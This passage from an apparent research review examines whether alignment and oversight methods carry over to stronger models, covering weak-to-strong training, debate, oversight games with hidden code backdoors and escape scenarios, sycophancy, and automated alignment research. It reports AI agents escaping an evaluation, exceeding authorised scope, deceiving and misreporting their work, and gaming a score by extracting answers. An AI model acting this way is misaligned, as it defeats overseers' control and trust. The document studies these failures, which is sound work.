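The selective method does best throughout, but on BoolQ with the weaker supervisor it still leaves 85% of the gap open. In 2023 the confidence loss seemed to help most when the gap was large. Here, on BoolQ, it helps with the better supervisor but makes the student worse than its supervisor when the gap is large. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several methods in its own weak-to-strong experiments, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement. So anyone who plans to use these methods needs to know which kind of task they have, and the usual way to find out is to compare the student's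 answers with the correct ones.

The selective method also relies on ground truth, because it uses other datasets with known answers to train the model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. Lang and colleagues found that this ability carried over from one subject to another and from easier to harder questions. It would have to carry over much further to work on questions that nobody can answer.

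Theoretical work suggests that some of these limits won't go away with more data. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that a model has several hidden ways of responding, and that aligning it changes only how often it uses each. For instance, it might reason carefully about a mathematics question or answer it like a hasty forum post. The weak model's examples illustrate careful reasoning but contain mistakes. If developers train the strong model directly on those examples, it learns some of the mistakes. In label refinement, developers instead show the strong model the examples and ask it to write better labels. The model then has to guess which way of responding the examples illustrate, and sometimes it guesses wrong.

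Under these assumptions, both methods retain some error no matter how many examples there are. Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised third procedure that converges on the right answer, so the necessary information is available in principle, but they say the procedure may not be practical for real tasks. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers.

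Another theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, so that when it is 80% confident it is right about 80% of the time, and the strong student must not train on its labels for too long. Under certain assumptions, the student can outperform the supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Disagreement can therefore be a good sign, but developers would also see it if the student had made errors of its own.

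Some newer methods have succeeded only when the gap between the weak and strong models was small. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) says that weak-to-strong generalization has poor robustness, and proposes cleaner training samples, produced by comparing the weak model before and after its own alignment training. The method improved on the untrained strong models by about 16.5% on average. But the weak models had 3 billion parameters and the strong ones 7 or 8 billion, a much narrower gap than in Burns and colleagues' experiments, and the gap between people and future models may be wider still.

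### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in a clever argument, but the other debater may be able to, and has every reason to point it out. Unlike the weak-to-strong experiments, debate includes a system with reasons to mislead, because one debater usually has to defend a wrong answer.

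Researchers proposed debate in 2018 and first tested it on images, with debaters revealing information that helped a limited judge classify them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews the work that followed. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI system, arguing for one answer that may be right or wrong. In several experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Debate can beat consultancy in this setting because the debaters bring out evidence from the passage. When researchers moved on to mathematics, programming and logic in 2024, with judges weaker than the debaters, the gains over consultancy were smaller.

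This fits the distinction between gaps in information and gaps in ability. The right quotation is enough for a judge who only lacks a passage, but a judge who can't follow the mathematics may see every relevant line and still not know who is right. Theorists also worry that a debater may win with an argument too tangled for the judge to evaluate, and a 2025 variant of debate aims to reduce this risk.

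The 2026 study tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than consultancy or seeing the answer alone, and finds that it helps. It covers only subjects in which researchers can verify the answers, and it describes this as a narrower prerequisite for using debate in oversight. So the experiment includes a gap in ability and a reason to mislead, but researchers still have the ground truth. A safety case built on debate, which some researchers have sketched, would need debate to work where researchers can't verify the answers.

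Most of these experiments use a weak AI model as the judge, on the assumption that it resembles a person facing a stronger system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A gain that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if debate had no effect. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines, and most settings showed no comparable gain. Debate may therefore be more useful for human supervisors than experiments with AI judges suggest. Good results with AI judges are also weaker evidence about people than the assumption implies.

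The study also found that human accuracy on related subtopics was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. It describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value is 1.0, so the result doesn't really support that claim. Even after a debate, the human judges were wrong about two times in five.

Researchers can run a debate on a question with no known answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did this with subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters had access to a ground truth. It found that debaters persuaded the judge more when they argued for what they already believed. This would give honest arguments an advantage if the debaters' beliefs were right, but it would help a mistaken debater just as much. The study could not report how accurate the judge was, because accuracy is not defined for such questions. In any experiment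 that removes the ground truth completely, researchers can measure whether judges are persuaded or consistent, but not whether the oversight worked.

### How oversight scales with the gap

Most of the experiments so far compare a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch something, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Models play against each other in both roles, and each model gets two Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

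p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the Guard's score and E_H the Houdini's. With equal scores the Guard wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24% of the time, and if it is 400 behind, 9%.

They then plotted these scores against general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game is flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off when further gains in general ability no longer help. For each game, they used the parts of this shape that the data supported.

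There were four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the Guard reviews the program. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome. The last column of the table gives estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points above the initial Guard in general ability.

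| Game | How skill changed with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate scores far higher than the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

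These estimates allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. All the stages have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If both sides' skill rises one point for each point of general ability, n equal stages succeed with probability

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n),

where G is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D is how far the Houdini's score in the game exceeds that Guard's. Take G = 400. If a Guard would beat a Houdini of equal general ability 91% of the time (D = 0), one stage succeeds with probability 50%, two with 58% and three with 56%, so two are best. If equals are evenly matched (D = 400), one stage gives 9% and two give 6%. Working in stages therefore helps only where catching a system is a good deal easier than evading capture,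 and even then not by very much in this example.

The percentages in the table are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The 14 models' Arena ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The estimates extend the straight lines beyond the data and assume that they never level off. They also treat each stage as independent, although a subtle fault that gets past one Guard may well get past the next. And they assume that a model that has passed one stage can be relied on as a Guard, which the games did not test. The Debate results come from only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset, judges with more general ability hardly did better.

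The slopes may not measure the abilities that matter. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of less capable models. If this continues, the Houdinis' advantage will stop growing when nearly all their backdoors work, and 10% is too pessimistic. If future models also learn to hide backdoors better, 10% may be too optimistic. In Wargames, the researchers found that stronger Houdinis used much the same strategies as weaker ones. A scientist named Dr Anya Sharma, who seems to be a character from a chatbot site, appeared in 12% of the stories, which suggests that the game partly measured which plots were familiar to the narrator.

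Engels and colleagues reproduced the capability gap and the reasons to mislead, although the Houdinis misled only because a prompt told them to. The researchers always knew the correct answer, such as who the killer was or whether a program contained a backdoor. The inputs became harder only because stronger Houdinis made better moves.

An advantage of fitted curves is that researchers can use later models to test, and possibly disprove, them. The strongest model in the study was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Researchers could use the original curves to predict how often the old Guards would catch the new Houdinis, then run the games and compare the results with the predictions.

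## How well results have carried over between models

Comparing models trained over the past few years partly tests the premise that a result found in one model will hold in the next. The record is longest and most regular for abilities. Researchers have tracked dispositions and alignment methods across far fewer models, and in most of those cases something changed from one model to the next.

### Abilities as models grow

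The steadiest quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or word fragment. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. If C is the computing used in training, and developers choose the best model size for it, then

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Training a model with ten times the compute lowers its loss by about 11%. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success on part of a programming benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

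Most people care about scores on particular tasks rather than the loss itself, though, and those scores have improved less regularly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Models in the GPT-3 family got almost no simple arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

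Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the score for whole answers goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. Counting correct digits instead makes the improvement look gradual. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

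The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, since a model that gets 3% of sums right is useless to them. But a researcher who had measured accuracy on each digit in small models could have predicted the jump.

Later work suggests that a better metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and used this to predict when it would appear without that training. In some cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing. That is useful, but the range is much smaller than the ten-thousandfold range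 over which OpenAI predicted the loss.

Larger models also did worse on some tasks. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) offered prizes for finding such tasks and described eleven of them in *Inverse Scaling*. In one, the model has to finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word. Asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", a larger model was more likely to write "fonder", because it had memorised the saying better. Researchers at Google tested the eleven tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing as any in the contest. Performance still declined steadily as models got larger on only four of the tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again.

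So a trend can hold over every model researchers have tested and then reverse in the next one. These studies also had favourable conditions, because they mostly compared models that differed in little besides size, and often had many sizes to plot. Studies of alignment methods usually have two or three models to compare. Successive generations of a commercial model also differ in data and training methods, often in ways outsiders can't see.

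### Inoculation midtraining at three sizes

Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that teach both a useful skill and a bad habit. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which they prompt the model during training to behave badly. The model then learns to associate the bad behaviour with the prompt, and shows less of it when the prompt is absent.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create this tie earlier, in midtraining. They added an invented word to the model's vocabulary as the name of a "quarantine" mode. Because the word is new, it has no earlier associations, and developers can stop the model from producing it. The experiment had four steps:

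1. They trained a base model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, in which AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. They mixed in the same amount of ordinary training text.
2. They trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the mode.
3. They trained it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. The instructions at the start of each one placed the model in quarantine mode.
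4. They tested the model without the invented word.

This worked fairly well with a 120-billion-parameter model. On questions like those in the dangerous training data, the model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same instructions in the third step but none of the synthetic documents. On six broader tests, which included the model's stated goals and its willingness to help with forbidden requests, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to normal use.

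They then applied the same setup to a smaller model (30 billion parameters) and a larger one (550 billion) from the same family. The method was not consistently effective on the smaller model. On the larger one, it significantly reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made no notable difference on questions like those in the training data.

However, the researchers had tuned the setup at 120 billion parameters, where they chose the types of document and the number of tokens. The number of tokens mattered a good deal at that size. Training on 10 million had little effect, a fresh set of 300 million gave misalignment rates of 26% on questions like the training data and 19% on the broader tests, and 1.8 billion gave 38% and 26%. If the best amount of data depends on the size of the model, 300 million tokens may be the wrong amount for the other two. We therefore can't tell from this experiment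 whether the method itself fails at other sizes or only these settings do.

How much this matters for an alignment scheme depends on whether developers could retune the method on the target model. Retuning would require them to measure how misaligned each version was. That was easy here because the misaligned answers were obviously wrong, such as telling a person with chest pain to take ibuprofen. It would be much harder with a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem in their weak-to-strong experiments, where they needed the correct answers to find the best moment to stop training.

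More than the settings may have changed. At 120 billion parameters, documents about harmless quirks, such as relating every question to baking, reduced misalignment less than documents about unsafe behaviour did. This was the main evidence that the meaning of the documents mattered. At 550 billion, documents about safe behaviour did about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. The method may therefore work partly through a different mechanism in the larger model. Steel's process tracing is meant to find this sort of difference.

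The method was also fragile within a single model. When O'Brien and colleagues told the 120-billion-parameter model in ordinary English that it was in "sandbox mode", the share of misaligned answers to questions like those in the training data rose from 21% to 38%. With "quarantine mode", it rose to 51%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on those questions and about as well on the broader tests, so the researchers don't recommend their method as a replacement.

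### Sycophancy in successive Gemini models

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Earlier studies found that larger models were more sycophantic, perhaps because they are better at working out what the user wants. If sycophancy always increased with model size, developers could plan for it.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested the idea on eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations. Each model received 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement, such as a request to confirm that the user had invented a new colour. The models answered with no added instructions, with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and with a longer procedure for checking claims before answering. Another AI model scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5 (very sycophantic). Only two of the generations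 allow a comparison between the larger model, Pro, and the smaller one, Flash, because generation 2.0 had no Pro version.

| Generation | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

The larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one in generation 2.5 but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0, so extrapolating from the first pair would have given the wrong order for the second.

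The second difference is very small, however. Every model was given the same 350 prompts, so the responses are not independent. Keough calculates that they carry about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, so his published confidence intervals should be more than twice as wide. The first row therefore shows a fairly clear difference, but the second may be close to a tie.

The scores also average over three conditions, two of which added instructions that removed much of the sycophancy. Without those instructions, the generation 3.0 Pro models were still slightly less sycophantic than Flash overall. But in the worst category, in which users demand praise for their own intelligence or abilities, the larger Pro models were again more sycophantic, scoring 3.19 and 3.29 to Flash's 2.64. Whether the pattern reversed in the newer generation therefore depends on which prompts one counts.

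Other reasons for caution are that the study has a single author and that its main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and received the lowest score. A judge from another company scored 582 of the responses, and its scores showed no sign that the Gemini judge favoured its own generation, but the sample was too small to rule this out. The "Pro" score for generation 3.0 combines two versions. Pro and Flash may differ in training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size in either generation.

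Comparing whole generations is somewhat more robust. With no special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5, then fell to 2.01. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, while average sycophancy over all three conditions went from 1.43 to 1.42. The more capable model was therefore about as sycophantic as the earlier one, at least on these prompts.

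The short instruction's effect carried over between models better than sycophancy itself did. The instruction produced the lowest average sycophancy in all three generations and lowered the score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. It beat the longer checking procedure on seven of the eight versions. The exception was Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the newest, so a developer who had chosen the short instruction based on older models would have made a slightly worse choice for that one.

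### Predicting how training on one value changes others

Tracking a property across models shows whether it changed, but usually only after the developer has trained the new model. Predicting the change would be more useful. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of alignment training. Teaching a model one value can unintentionally shift others. For example, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

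They began with 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They then trained separate copies of a model, each on a single value, and observed each copy's choices in thousands of scenarios where two values conflict. If a is the original model's score for following some second value, and a′ is the trained copy's score, then the effect of the training on that value is

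G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a G of 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. They calculated G for 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, using two training methods and four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers tried to predict these effects before doing the training. For each value, they recorded the activity of the network's units on responses that supported the value and on responses that opposed it, and took the difference. Values with similar differences tended to affect each other in training, and the best methods based on this activity reached a correlation of 0.45 between the predicted and actual effects. Another method compared written descriptions of the values, on the assumption that similar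 descriptions mean related behaviour. Its predictions were barely related to the actual effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

No method of this kind could achieve a correlation above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects of training can differ. For instance, teaching honesty might make a model more cautious without caution making it more honest. If the quantities followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.45 would put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the written descriptions and about 86% at the ceiling. The predictions are therefore informative, but developers could not rely on them to rule out a particular side effect.

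Liu and colleagues also examined which values resemble each other inside each of the models they studied. The patterns were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models and training methods. They then used another Olmo model to sort values into four groups. This grouping matched the effects of training in both the Qwen and Olmo models, and did better overall than two existing classifications of values. These results support the suggestion, made earlier by Wentworth among others, that different networks may arrive at similar concepts. But the models are all fairly small by current standards and learned from broadly similar text, so the agreement may not extend to much more capable models.

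The researchers read the internal activity from the same base model whose training they wanted to predict, so the predictions did not have to carry over from one model to another. This is still helpful, because a developer has the target's base model before starting its alignment training and could examine it then instead of relying entirely on its predecessor. Doing so partly avoids the extrapolator's circle, because some of the target already exists. It would not help developers who have to choose a scheme before they train the base model.

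### Staying within authorised scope

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

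The improvement did not last into the next version. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking first.

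The regression may be connected with improvements elsewhere. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. That explanation is plausible, because an access restriction and a broken tool are both obstacles, and training a model to persist may not teach it to treat them differently. But OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that the shelved model was not the one involved in a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot.

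Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving an earlier version. OpenAI had also resumed paused training of its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores may therefore hide a decline in alignment.

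GPT-6 Astra's 0% on OpenAI's test of unauthorised action made it look far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not do better on every test of this kind. Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on. The attacks were simulated. OpenAI had based its test on an incident it already knew about, which may explain part of the difference.

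Monitoring by other means became harder over the same period. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

This episode is more encouraging about testing than about transfer. OpenAI detected the regression and held the model back, but the regression occurred even though the step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 was presumably small compared with the step from any present model to the systems that alignment schemes are meant for. However, OpenAI may have changed the training in a way it could easily have avoided, and outsiders don't know which of its alignment methods it had kept.

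### A retrospective test

None of these comparisons was designed to measure whether alignment methods still work after a large gain in capability. One proposal is to test this with existing models. Researchers would take an old model, such as GPT-4o from 2024, and develop the best alignment methods they could using only that model. They would then apply those methods, unchanged, to a much newer model, at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The aim would be to see whether methods from the GPT-4o period could have prevented something like the attack on Hugging Face.

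The researchers would have to freeze the method's details as well as the general idea. Inoculation midtraining did well or badly at the same model size depending on the number of tokens, so they would have to fix beforehand either that number or a rule for calculating it, worked out on old models. They would also have to fix the criterion for success. A second version of the test could allow retuning on the newer model. If the frozen method failed and the retuned one succeeded, the idea would have carried over without its settings.

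Hindsight is harder to exclude, because researchers today know how newer models misbehave and will tend to choose methods that suit those failures, even if they never work with a newer model. They could reduce the problem by using only methods published before a certain date, with the published settings. They would also need a version of the newer model without its developer's own alignment training, which few people outside the developer could obtain.

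The newer model must misbehave often enough without treatment for an improvement to be visible. If it exceeds its scope in 48% of untreated runs, the chance of ten clean runs in a row by luck is about 1 in 700. If the untreated rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row without any treatment. Trying many methods also makes it more likely that a worthless one will pass. If 20 worthless methods each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The researchers would need to choose their main candidate in advance or repeat the test on any method that passed.

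The closest work so far has only some of these features. O'Brien and colleagues kept a setup nearly fixed across models, but they used models from one family and did not try to span several years of progress. Keough's short instruction worked unchanged in three generations of models. But he didn't develop it on the oldest generation alone, and telling a model not to flatter people is much easier than preventing a capable agent from hacking its way out of a test. The weak-to-strong experiments spanned a huge gap in computing, but used small models in place of people. Anthropic has also taken methods that its automated researchers found in one setting and tried them in others.

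Some invented figures illustrate how much a result could change our confidence. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that methods developed on today's models will work on models as far ahead of them as GPT-5.6 Sol is of GPT-4o. Suppose also that a frozen method would pass with probability 0.8 if that claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A pass would then raise the claim's probability to 0.63, and a failure would lower it to about 0.10. An ordinary demonstration of a subtask would justify a far smaller change.

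A run of successful transfers over large gaps between models is some evidence that methods generally transfer, since it would be more likely if they do than if they don't. One sceptic has objected that such tests can only give a negative answer, because we learn from a success only that methods carried over between two past models, while the step that matters lies in the future and may be irreversible. Past successes indeed can't prove that the next transfer will work, and they would be weaker evidence if the next step differed in kind from the earlier ones, for example if the newer system were the first that could reliably deceive its testers.

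A failure would also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o was not very good at long autonomous tasks, so researchers limited to it could hardly have observed agents breaking out of an evaluation, let alone tried to prevent it. They might have failed only because the problem had not yet appeared in their model. Repeating the test with a smaller gap between models could show whether they could have solved it by working on GPT-5. But researchers preparing for the target model today may be in the same position, because the problems that matter most may not yet occur in any model they can study.

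## Which parts of automated alignment research have been shown to work

One response to this difficulty is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Researchers will have to quickly solve any problems that appear only in later models, and AI systems work much faster than people. OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2023. According to the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever wanted to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. They gave themselves four years.

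By 2026, AI agents had shown that they can do the engineering work in alignment research and find training methods that raise a score people have chosen. There is much less evidence that they can choose what to measure or judge what a good result implies about a more capable model.

### The scheme and its subtasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical version of the scheme before criticising it. In this version, AI development is a series of increasingly capable agents. Researchers first build Agent 0, which can do experimental work, and confirm that it isn't scheming. People and many copies of Agent 0 then research how to align Agent 1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys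 Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the work at each stage, in the hope that each agent is close enough in ability to the next one to manage the research.

This research has at least six subtasks:

1. Write the code, run the experiments and fix whatever breaks.
2. Search for a method that improves a given measure.
3. Choose the measure.
4. Decide which ideas to pursue and when to give one up.
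5. Judge what a result implies about the next agent.
6. Combine many results into one verdict.

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. The first two subtasks are mostly crisp and the other four mostly fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

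Success at one subtask is weak evidence that a model can do the others. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for research agents, notes that even within paper review, showing that an agent can spot a known error takes different evidence than showing that it can give the author useful comments.

### A search with a single score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem from Burns and colleagues' experiments. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. On the main dataset, these two models predicted which of two chat answers people preferred. Each method's score was its PGR, the share of the performance gap it recovered.

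The agents proposed their own ideas, wrote the code, trained the models and shared their findings with each other. They had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working ten hours a day for a week would work 140, and the people were adjusting existing methods. But the agents cost about $22 an hour, so this hardly matters to a laboratory deciding whether to use them, and the difference in PGR is very large.

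Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that besides providing the score, the researchers suggested a different and deliberately vague starting point to each agent, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents all settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human PGR. So people still did some of the fourth subtask, deciding which ideas to pursue.

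The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics dataset, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it. On a coding dataset, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by chance. Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR went up.

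Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this cheating. When they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks, and limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But an agent that can check its score without limit is still partly fitting its method to the test, so 0.97 is probably a little too high.

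The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on the mathematics and coding datasets, allowing themselves to adjust settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse on coding. This method relied on the strong model's knowledge from before training, which was much more limited for code.

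The last trial was on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but in the full report Wen and colleagues identify a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original dataset. If the full report is right, nobody has reported a production-scale trial of the method with a PGR of 0.97.

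In this method, before any training, researchers ask the strong model which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one. They then estimate how often the weak model's labels are wrong in different circumstances. They combine these estimates with the strong model's preferences to get a probability that each label is correct, train the strong model on those probabilities, and repeat the process twice with the improved model's preferences. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of asking was too crude, since they only had it choose A or B without reasoning first.

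### Ten known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour on one processor.

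Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untreated model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises neglect of any one benchmark. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of three gaps gets 0.43, although the ordinary average is 0.63. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. They also ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, and a third judges the conversation.

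The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the top method also improved on the untreated model's score on the hidden benchmark. When the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the improvement persisted, and Petri showed less of the bad behaviour for almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues had 28 people with experience in AI safety propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about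 8 points too high. The researchers acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, is less careful. The 20% averages six people's ideas, while the 85% averages runs that each kept the best of many attempts. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

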